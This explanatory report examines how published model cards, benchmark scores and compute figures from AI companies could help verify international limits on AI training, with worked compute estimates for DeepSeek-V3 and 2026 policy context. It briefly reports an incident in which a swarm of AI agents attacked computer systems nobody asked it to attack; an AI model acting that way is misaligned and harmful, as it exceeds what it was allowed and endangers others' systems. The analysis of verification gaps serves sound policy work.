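# Using voluntary capability claims from AI companies to verify international agreements

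## What AI agreements would limit and what companies publish

Governments and AI companies have begun to discuss limits on how capable AI models may become and how fast they may improve. A state that accepted such a limit would want to know whether the other parties were complying. AI companies already publish a good deal of relevant information, including test scores, safety documents and occasional figures about training. They publish it for customers, investors and other researchers, and no treaty requires them to.

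An AI agreement between two states might limit how much computation can be used to train a model, or what a model can do. A company in one state might then announce that it trained its newest model with less computation than the limit, or that the model scored below the agreed threshold. The rival state cannot rely on this announcement alone, because the company chose what to disclose and how to define it, and stands to gain or lose by the answer. But that state can consider the announcement as evidence alongside satellite images, chip sales and outside testers' results.

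### Compute, benchmarks and model cards

Developers train a modern AI model by using specialised chips to adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips working together would need about 116 days. Training on that scale requires buildings, electricity and scarce hardware, all of which outsiders might notice.

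Compute is only a stand-in for what worries governments, which is what the finished model can do. The most capable models tend to come from the largest training runs, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verifying AI agreements, and this makes training compute a useful but imperfect proxy. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that thinks powerful AI, built under present conditions, would most likely kill everyone.)

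Developers and outsiders usually measure a model's capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. Public leaderboards rank models by benchmark score or by user votes. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a model card, a document describing the model's tests, uses and risks. A longer model card is called a system card.

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement do what it requires. The monitor is the state or international body that judges whether they do. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and intelligence work, from cooperative ones, in which a state tries to demonstrate its own compliance. Reading company publications is unilateral in that a monitor needs nobody's permission to read a model card, but like cooperative methods it relies on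 evidence from the side being checked. Unlike a satellite photograph of a data centre, a model card depends on the company's honesty.

Harack and colleagues consider unilateral methods of limited use for rules about computation, because a state cannot reliably find out in detail what computations another state runs. It can see only broad signs, such as investment in chips and power supply. Company claims are worth using despite the awkwardness because they cover details that satellites miss: which model was trained, how much training it received, and what the result was.

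### Where international talks stand

As of early December 2026, no international agreement sets a binding limit on training compute or AI model capabilities. The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did agree to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would notify the other about. Of these two gaps, the lack of notification rules matters more to a monitor, because a duty to notify is a first step toward a duty to declare.

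The two governments did not describe even this much in the same way. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to the term. It said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council, quoted by ChinaTechNews.com in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), confirmed an "AI Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur "in November 2026". The difference doesn't matter here, but in an agreement with numerical terms, a difference that small between two official texts could decide whether a party had broken it.

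Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account described no specific safety mechanism.

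Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more definite result the next day, saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how this would work. Company publications would hardly help verify such an agreement, because it concerns how armed forces use AI, not how developers build it. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort.

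Over the summer, the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the G7 invited AI executives to join its leaders at Évian (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The US and Chinese presidents could next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

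Companies made the most specific commitments of the autumn. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six American firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one page for signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) notes that Huang has since resigned.

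Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not break into outside systems.
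- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements for now, but the companies left open the possibility that governments might later turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the firms to police themselves. Those around the table disagreed about how much they had settled. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

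These four layers are of little use to a foreign monitor. None sets a numerical limit on compute or capability, no Chinese developer signed, and the auditors report to the company's own board. The external audit would be more useful if companies published its findings, because a monitor would then have a second account of the model from someone other than its maker.

### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

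Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is among the companies that any limit would bind, and Amodei had already asked for more than the accord contains. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, similarly misaligned, could take over the entire internet.

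Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, does not mean a halt to training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of an employee, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
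2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of such coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison works well within one country but less well between rivals, because a bank supervisor answers to a government that the bank already obeys. China has no such evaluator inside Anthropic, and the United States has none inside a Chinese lab. Until the two governments agree to exchange such access, each depends heavily on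 what the other's companies choose to publish.

The plan also changed the purpose of those publications. Companies used to publish benchmark scores mainly to sell their models and contribute to research. Once a company says it is holding back, or asks its rivals to, the scores also become evidence of whether anyone is holding back. The company then has reasons to want both high and low scores, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have long accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation for its own advantage.

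In November, Amodei returned to the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He reported that Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators, and he outlined principles for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and called for coordination with China alongside continued export controls.

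### The kinds of limit under discussion

Proposals for what an agreement might actually restrict fall into four groups, and they make very different demands on a monitor.

A compute cap limits how much compute may be used to train a model. Training compute requires physical hardware, which inspectors can count, but a fixed cap becomes less effective as developers learn to get more capability from the same number of operations. Harack and colleagues assume for planning purposes that such progress may be rapid.

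A capability ceiling limits how well a model may perform on an agreed measure. OpenAI has made its own proposal for "common limits". A ceiling addresses the danger more directly than a compute cap does, but it depends on tests, and MIRI's researchers judge that capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them. A developer might also submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses.

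A third idea is to limit the share of a company's compute that goes into improving models rather than serving customers. This is relevant to Amodei's worry about AI that builds AI, but a monitor could apply the limit only with reports of how each company divides its compute. MIRI's researchers point out that most chips that can run a finished model can also train a new one, so a company's statement that certain chips only serve users also needs checking.

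Finally, an agreement could require a minimum period between the end of training and release, during which developers and outsiders test the model. The release date is public, but usually only the company knows when training ended. The company could also use the model heavily internally during that period, unless the agreement counted internal use as deployment.

No complete verification system is ready for any of these. MIRI believes inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips almost immediately. However, counting chips does not reveal what they compute. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified facility that could examine sensitive computations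 without exposing their content. If states want limits sooner, they will have to rely on weaker evidence, and voluntary company claims are among the easiest to collect.

### Voluntary claims and treaty declarations

A voluntary claim is a statement about a model or its training that a company publishes although no agreement requires it to. A declaration is a formal statement of facts that an agreement requires a party to make. They may deserve different treatment even when they contain the same number.

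A developer might state in a model card that it used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. It may have counted only the main training run and left out later rounds of training. It may have used a larger, unreleased model to produce the training data and ignored that model's compute. It may also have other models that it has never mentioned. These omissions need not be dishonest, because nobody told the developer what to count. The unmentioned models are the most serious gap for a monitor, because a compute cap is a promise that no one in the country has trained a model above the limit. Harack and colleagues list the burden of proof for negative claims like this one among the particular challenges of verifying AI agreements.

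The drafters of a declaration can close many of these gaps in advance by defining which operations count, requiring an entry for every model above a certain size, setting a date for the report and making a government answerable for it. The government could still lie, but under a well-drafted agreement a false declaration would itself be a breach, even if the party had stayed below the cap. Failing to submit a required declaration would also be a breach. A false statement in a company's model card might cause the company trouble at home, but it would not breach an international agreement. The company could also stop publishing its training figures, and a monitor that relied on them would have no grounds for complaint.

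## Choosing the claims that bear on a limit

An analyst at a monitoring body first has to pick out the statements that bear on a given limit. One model release can bring a system card, a price list, benchmark scores and several posts by employees, most of which will be irrelevant to that limit. In the table, a statement is direct evidence if it concerns the quantity that the agreement restricts, and indirect evidence if the analyst needs further assumptions to infer that quantity from it.

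| Published statement | Compute cap | Capability ceiling | Limit on the share of compute used to improve models | Minimum testing period before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | Direct | Indirect | Indirect | None |
| Parameter and token counts | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | None |
| GPU-hours of training | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | None |
| Benchmark scores | Indirect | Direct, if the agreement uses the same test | None | None |
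| Pretraining loss | Indirect | Direct, if the agreement sets the ceiling in loss | None | Indirect, if dated |
| Price and speed | Indirect, weak | Indirect, weak | None | None |
| Release dates | None | None | None | Direct, for the end of the period only |
| Division of compute by purpose | Indirect | None | Direct | None |
| Securities filings | Indirect | None | Indirect | None |

Direct evidence can still be false, and indirect evidence is sometimes better. Parameter counts, token counts (tokens are the fragments of text a model learns from) and GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran) let an outsider estimate training compute with simple arithmetic. Price and speed are much weaker clues. A smaller model is usually cheaper and faster to run, but a company can also buy better chips or cut its price to win customers.

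OpenAI has proposed "common limits" that would rest partly on pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Under the proposal, as Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would stop at an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough to go on. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

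Few statements are relevant to a limit on how companies divide their compute, and those are new. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company log each job its chips run and publish the totals by type. They argue that the basic version of their scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat.

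Securities filings usually cover a whole company, so they show roughly how much it spends overall but not how much it spends on a particular model. Even a cost figure for one model can be misleading if it covers more than the final training run. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, of which only $2 million went on the final pretraining run. An analyst who converted the full $10 million into training compute would have overestimated the compute used in that run about fivefold.

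The wording of a claim matters as much as its subject. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, includes a statement that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in early December. He said that most of the Claude models released this year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and often far less. This is direct evidence about a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but it doesn't show that any particular model stayed under the cap, because McCandlish named none and "most" allows exceptions. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took the claim to be about Anthropic's frontier models. Another user replied that it was about most of the year's releases, so the largest models might well have used more.

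Claims about safety are often even harder to check. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. An analyst should therefore start with claims that name a model, give a quantity and explain what went into it, because these are the claims that other evidence could disprove.

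### Declared and undeclared uses of compute

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, offer the clearest account of where such claims fit. Their working paper, which the American research organisation RAND published in July 2025, concerns computing on a large scale, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They divide a monitor's job into two checks, each with two parts:

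- **Declared uses comply with the rules.** The developer really did the training or other work that it declared, and the resulting models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires.
- **There are no undeclared uses.** Known data centres did no large-scale work beyond what their owners declared, and nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

If all of this holds, the party must be complying. Baker and colleagues envisage confidential declarations that include model weights (the trained parameters), data and code. A company's public claim cannot replace such a declaration, but it can contradict one. Suppose a government declared that a model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but the developer's technical paper gave parameter and token counts that implied twice as much. The monitor could then ask a precise question about that model. Under a capability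 ceiling, a benchmark score can also contradict a declaration, for example if a company advertises a much higher score than its government declared.

Company claims are almost useless for finding undeclared uses. A developer that hides a training run will not publish a model card for it, so the monitor sees no card, just as it would if the run had never happened. Testing public products does not solve this because, as Baker and colleagues note, it would miss anything non-public, such as a large disinformation operation or unsafe research inside a company.

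There are small exceptions. Suppliers' public statements might expose a data centre that its owner has concealed. Developers also list contributors in their technical papers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, to show how many people work on such a project and might disclose a violation. A monitor with the right to interview staff could also choose people from these lists.

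The imbalance matters because a party that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If a monitor would catch nine in ten false declarations but only one in ten hidden training runs, a sensible cheat will hide the run, and the chance of detection is about one in ten. Collecting more model cards improves only the detection rate for false declarations, which was already high. An analyst with many documents on released models may greatly overestimate how much they know about compliance.

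### Why public information is only a supplement

Baker and colleagues identify six main layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover both checks alone. Three rely on hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Open-source information is on a separate list of 15 supplements, along with satellite images and financial audits. Each supplement either cannot complete any part of the checks or can clearly be evaded even when a monitor uses it well.

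Their specific reasons concern hidden data centres and hidden uses of AI. News reports and social media posts might reveal a secret data centre being built, especially if inspectors can then visit, but a careful state could still conceal one. Forbidden uses of AI might be detected through their economic, scientific or military effects, but perhaps only after they had caused harm or given someone an unfair advantage. It might also be hard to tell quickly whether a scientific advance came from forbidden AI, permitted AI or ordinary research. Company publications are also weak evidence because the party under suspicion may have written them.

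A weak check can still make cheating harder. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. It might have to hire one of the few firms with the right experience, whose employees could then reveal the project. Similarly, a company that publishes a false compute figure needs everyone who knows the true one to keep quiet.

### How much companies disclose

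*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of what is missing. It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, with one point for each sufficient disclosure about the company or its flagship model. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the research team compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, and the companies could respond before the scores became final.

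The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Individual cases give firmer evidence of decline. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed a training compute figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave none in 2025.

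On the nine indicators about compute, the average was just 26%:

| Developer | Share of compute indicators satisfied |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 44% |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 22% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 11% |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0% |

A score of 11% means meeting one indicator, which in all four cases was naming the company that provided the computing power. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training run used. Wan and colleagues also found that developers were most secretive about the models that outsiders estimated had used the most compute. The best evidence about compliance with a compute cap therefore comes from companies that are unlikely to be near it.

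Evidence about capability was easier to find but hard to check. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat them. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

These scores describe the flagship models of mid-2025. Companies have since said a little more, as McCandlish's statement shows, but Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found no company-reported compute figure for any of the leading models, and not even a crude outside estimate for almost all of those from the past year. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, reports that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. If an estimate were 10^26 FLOP, the true figure could then be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, so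 the estimate could not show whether a developer had respected a cap of 10^26.

### Models with little or no public record

Some models have no model card because their developers use them only internally. The loss curve Anthropic published in December included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model released at the time. OpenAI's chart, published two weeks earlier, also included an unreleased model from November. A monitor that read only model cards would have missed all four. This is a serious problem for a capability ceiling, because a country's most capable model may well be one the public cannot use.

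Giving outsiders access to a company helps, but the evidence they see may stay private. The independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information from the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so a foreign monitor at least knows roughly what evidence is missing.

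Companies may also release models with incomplete documentation. Wan and colleagues gave credit for evaluations only if the developer ran them before release and published them at the same time as the model. Nine of the 13 companies failed this test for risk evaluations, and Midjourney also failed it for capabilities. If a model card comes late, people may use the model for weeks before its developer has described it properly, and an analyst should record the length of that gap. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that compares AI companies' disclosures across model generations, can help analysts spot information that a developer has stopped including.

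Monitors will learn less from voluntary claims as governments take over more AI development, because state and military projects do not need to attract customers and may leave no public record. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that governments will play a major role in the most important future projects and that a well-resourced state will back any cheating. Chip inspections could still cover state projects, since they do not depend on published model cards.

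### Companies publish, but agreements bind states

A company's statements do not commit its government. If a developer announces a model above the cap, the monitor therefore has evidence of a possible breach but does not yet know whether the government ordered the training, tolerated it or was unaware of it.

It may not be clear which government should answer. A company based in one country can rent chips located in a second country from a cloud provider based in a third. Companies disclose the provider's name more often than any other compute detail, but the name does not show where the training took place.

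Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to settle such questions. A cloud provider or host government should usually notice a violation on its own chips or territory before an international monitor does. If it reports the violation, suspicion falls on the party it names, but silence may be a sign that it was complicit.

Until an agreement creates such duties, the monitor can ask the responsible government to confirm or correct a company's figure. The government's reply is then a statement by a party to the agreement. Some governments should be able to answer because, as Ritchie notes, AI companies already have to track their training compute for regulatory reporting. The monitor should also be consistent about which claims it takes up. Otherwise a government could cite its companies' convenient figures as proof of compliance and dismiss the awkward ones as marketing.

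### Keeping a record

A company can edit or delete a web page without telling anyone, so the analyst should save a dated copy of every claim on the day it appears, including claims in posts by senior employees. For instance, according to backslashN, only a post on X made it clear that McCandlish's figure covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining.

Model names are also unreliable. Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 companies, including Amazon, Meta and DeepSeek, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so the same name might refer to different models in March and June. All 13 did publish a change log, which is worth saving alongside the model card.

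For each claim, the file should contain:

- the exact words in the original language, the time of capture and a digital fingerprint of the saved file, so that others can tell if anyone has altered it
- the speaker's name and position, and the state or states that might have to answer for the claim
- the full name and version of the model, and whether it is public, limited to certain customers or internal
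- for a benchmark score, the version of the test, the prompts, the number of attempts and any tools the model could use
- for a compute figure, the unit, the stages of training it covers, and whether it includes experiments and failed runs

The analyst should log unsuccessful searches too, with the date and the places searched. If a company later claims that a figure was on its website all along, the monitor can check that claim against the log.

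## Estimating training compute from published figures

Developers seldom publish the total compute used to train a model, but some publish enough other figures for an analyst to calculate it. One standard method multiplies the model's size by the amount of text it was trained on. The other multiplies the number of chips by their running time and speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains both. The research group's database supplies most public estimates of training compute.

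### Counting operations

An operation count needs two published figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is approximately the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the parameters to calculate how to adjust them takes about four more.

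The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The count is therefore:

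6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get 6.0 × 10^25, about 18 times too much.

Token figures can also mislead, because the formula counts every token the model processed, including repeats. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens twice should report 20 trillion. The analyst should also find out how the developer counts operations. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition in one step, which Epoch AI counts as two operations. A developer that counts it as one will report half as much compute for the same training run.

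### Counting chip time

A hardware estimate starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Chip makers publish a chip's peak speed, which is the fastest rate at which it can perform operations. Chips run below peak speed in practice because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they reach, and Epoch AI puts it at 30% to 50% in typical large training runs.

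DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market. An H800 can perform about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in that time. At 30% to 50% utilisation, the estimate is between 2.8 × 10^24 and 4.7 × 10^24. The operation count of 3.3 × 10^24 is within this range, and the two methods match at a utilisation of about 35%.

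Epoch AI prefers operation counts where it has the figures, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess about utilisation. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on adapting existing models, shows how far off that guess can be. The developers measured utilisation at each stage of training a small model and applied the results to a large one. Utilisation was 85% for continued pretraining on long texts, 56% for one stage of reinforcement learning and about 35% for another. The total came to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times what they would have got by assuming 30% throughout.

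A monitor can sometimes put an upper limit on training compute without guessing utilisation. Chips cannot exceed their peak speed, so chips × time × peak speed gives a ceiling. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours for all stages of training, which could have produced at most about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, even with the chips' faster 8-bit arithmetic. If that figure is accurate, the training stayed well under a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

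### What the match between the two estimates shows

The match shows that DeepSeek's published figures are consistent with one another. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it claimed but reported its GPU-hours honestly, its utilisation would have been about 70%, well above the usual range. A developer that wanted to hide half its tokens would also need to under-report its GPU-hours, or its published figures would imply a utilisation of only about 17%.

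But a developer that halved both figures would still pass this check, because the operation count and the hardware estimate would both fall by half and the implied utilisation would stay at 35%. The comparison therefore catches careless or partial falsehoods much better than well-planned ones.

Anyone can independently confirm the parameter count, because DeepSeek published the model's weights, but nobody can determine the number of training tokens from the weights. DeepSeek's report also gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens and a cluster of 2,048 chips. Combined with the reported token count, these figures imply that pretraining took about 54 days. That fits the report's statement that it took less than two months, but it adds little independent support because these are mostly the same facts in another form.

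Even an honest count of GPU-hours would cover only the official training of one model. DeepSeek states that its figures exclude earlier research and the trial runs in which it compared architectures, algorithms and data. Its cost figure of $5.576 million has the same exclusions, because it is calculated from 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Neither figure includes DeepSeek's other models or the chips it owned but did not use for this run. A monitor could tolerate these gaps when enforcing a cap on each training run, but would need the missing information to enforce a limit on a company's total compute.

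### How number formats change the count

Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Fewer bits mean less precision but more speed, and an H800 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. DeepSeek did much of its training in an 8-bit format called FP8. An analyst who took the 8-bit peak speed and assumed 35% utilisation would get 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, double the operation count, because the chips ran at only about 17% of their 8-bit peak.

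Some developers do not report the number format they used in training. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one chip. Its developers did not report the format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits, so estimates of its training compute could differ by a factor of four.

The problem may grow with newer hardware. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who estimates the size of AI training runs, wrote that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster in FP8 than in a common 16-bit format.

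Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. A compute cap could use the same rule, which is simple and hard to dispute. However, a monitor estimating a site's training capacity from its chip inventory must then use the speed of the fastest number format the chips support. If it used the 16-bit speed of a Rubin chip, it might underestimate the site's capacity more than fourfold.

### Training that the usual count leaves out

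Pretraining accounted for about 96% of DeepSeek-V3's reported compute. Extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000 GPU-hours and post-training took 5,000, so an analyst could ignore both without much error. For a model released in 2026, four kinds of additional work could make an estimate based only on pretraining badly wrong.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the model towards the better ones. Each token the model generates takes about two operations per active parameter, even if the developer discards the attempt. Training on that token takes about six more. A count of pretraining tokens includes none of this compute. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models are trained.

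A developer can use one model to write training text, called synthetic data, for another. The standard formula counts the operations needed to learn from the text but not those needed to write it.

Through distillation, a developer can train a model to reproduce what another model does. DeepSeek gave V3 some of its reasoning ability this way, using a model from its R1 series, but the published GPU-hours for V3 do not include the R1 model's training. Explicit denials are useful here, such as Amodei's statement, reported by Epoch AI, that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in any way to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

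**Continued pretraining.** A developer can resume pretraining an old model and release the result under a new name. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both do this. Epoch AI's compute totals include the pretraining of any earlier model that a developer builds on, but totals from other sources may not.

The comparison chart in *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses compute figures that cover different parts of training for different models. Limite's figure covers pretraining, distillation and supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) but not reinforcement learning. The figure for a rival model, MiniCPM5 2B, covers one trillion tokens from a middle stage of training and omits the pretraining before that. The appendix explains this clearly, but an analyst who copied the numbers without reading it would make an invalid comparison.

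If an agreement capped training at 10^26 FLOP but counted only the training since the last release, a developer could split a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP into two versions of 7.5 × 10^25 each and stay under the cap both times. If it counted only pretraining, developers could move work into later stages. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan expects companies to respond to a limit on pretraining loss by applying heavy reinforcement learning to smaller models. He thinks they might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage.

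### Estimates for models with few published figures

The leading American developers generally do not publish parameter or token counts, so Epoch AI often estimates their models' training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, based on models whose compute it knows, and uses the curve to estimate how much compute a new model's score would normally require.

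Estimating compute from benchmark scores works best when developers are about equally efficient. For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. If a company finds a better training method that the curves do not reflect, its model will score as though it had used more compute, and the estimate will be too high. The estimate also cannot help to check a benchmark claim, because the analyst has already assumed that the scores are right.

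Published training costs can also give a rough estimate of compute. Suppose a company says that a model cost "tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $40 million at $4 per chip-hour, with H100 chips running at 30% of their 16-bit peak, the compute was about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it means $80 million at $2 per chip-hour, with the same chips running at 50% of their 8-bit peak, the compute was about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 13 times as much. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, but only the second puts the model over a 10^26 FLOP cap.

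Epoch AI gives each of its estimates a confidence label. Each label stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time:

| Label | Range around the estimate | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | The developer reports the main figures, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | Another important detail is missing, such as the number format |
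| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | The analyst must guess the hardware and training time, as with OpenAI's GPT-4 |

These ranges describe honest uncertainty. They do not allow for a developer that deliberately publishes false inputs.

### Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December 2026

McCandlish stated that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, which gave outside estimators a rare chance to check their estimates. Kaplan made the same statement on 4 December, adding that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure included reinforcement learning, so Anthropic had not arrived at it by leaving out the later stages of training.

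Kaplan did not name the estimates he had in mind. Epoch AI is the obvious candidate, and it had published these figures for earlier Claude models:

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 (range 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26) | Anthropic's comments on cost |
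| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with earlier Claude models |

Anthropic released all four models before 2026, so Kaplan's statement does not test the estimates for them. Only the estimate for Opus 4 exceeds 10^26, and Epoch AI labelled it speculative. Its 90% range runs from about 5 × 10^24 to nearly 5 × 10^27, so a true value well below 10^26 would not have been surprising. For the models Kaplan was describing, there was often no outside estimate to correct. Ritchie found that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough one.

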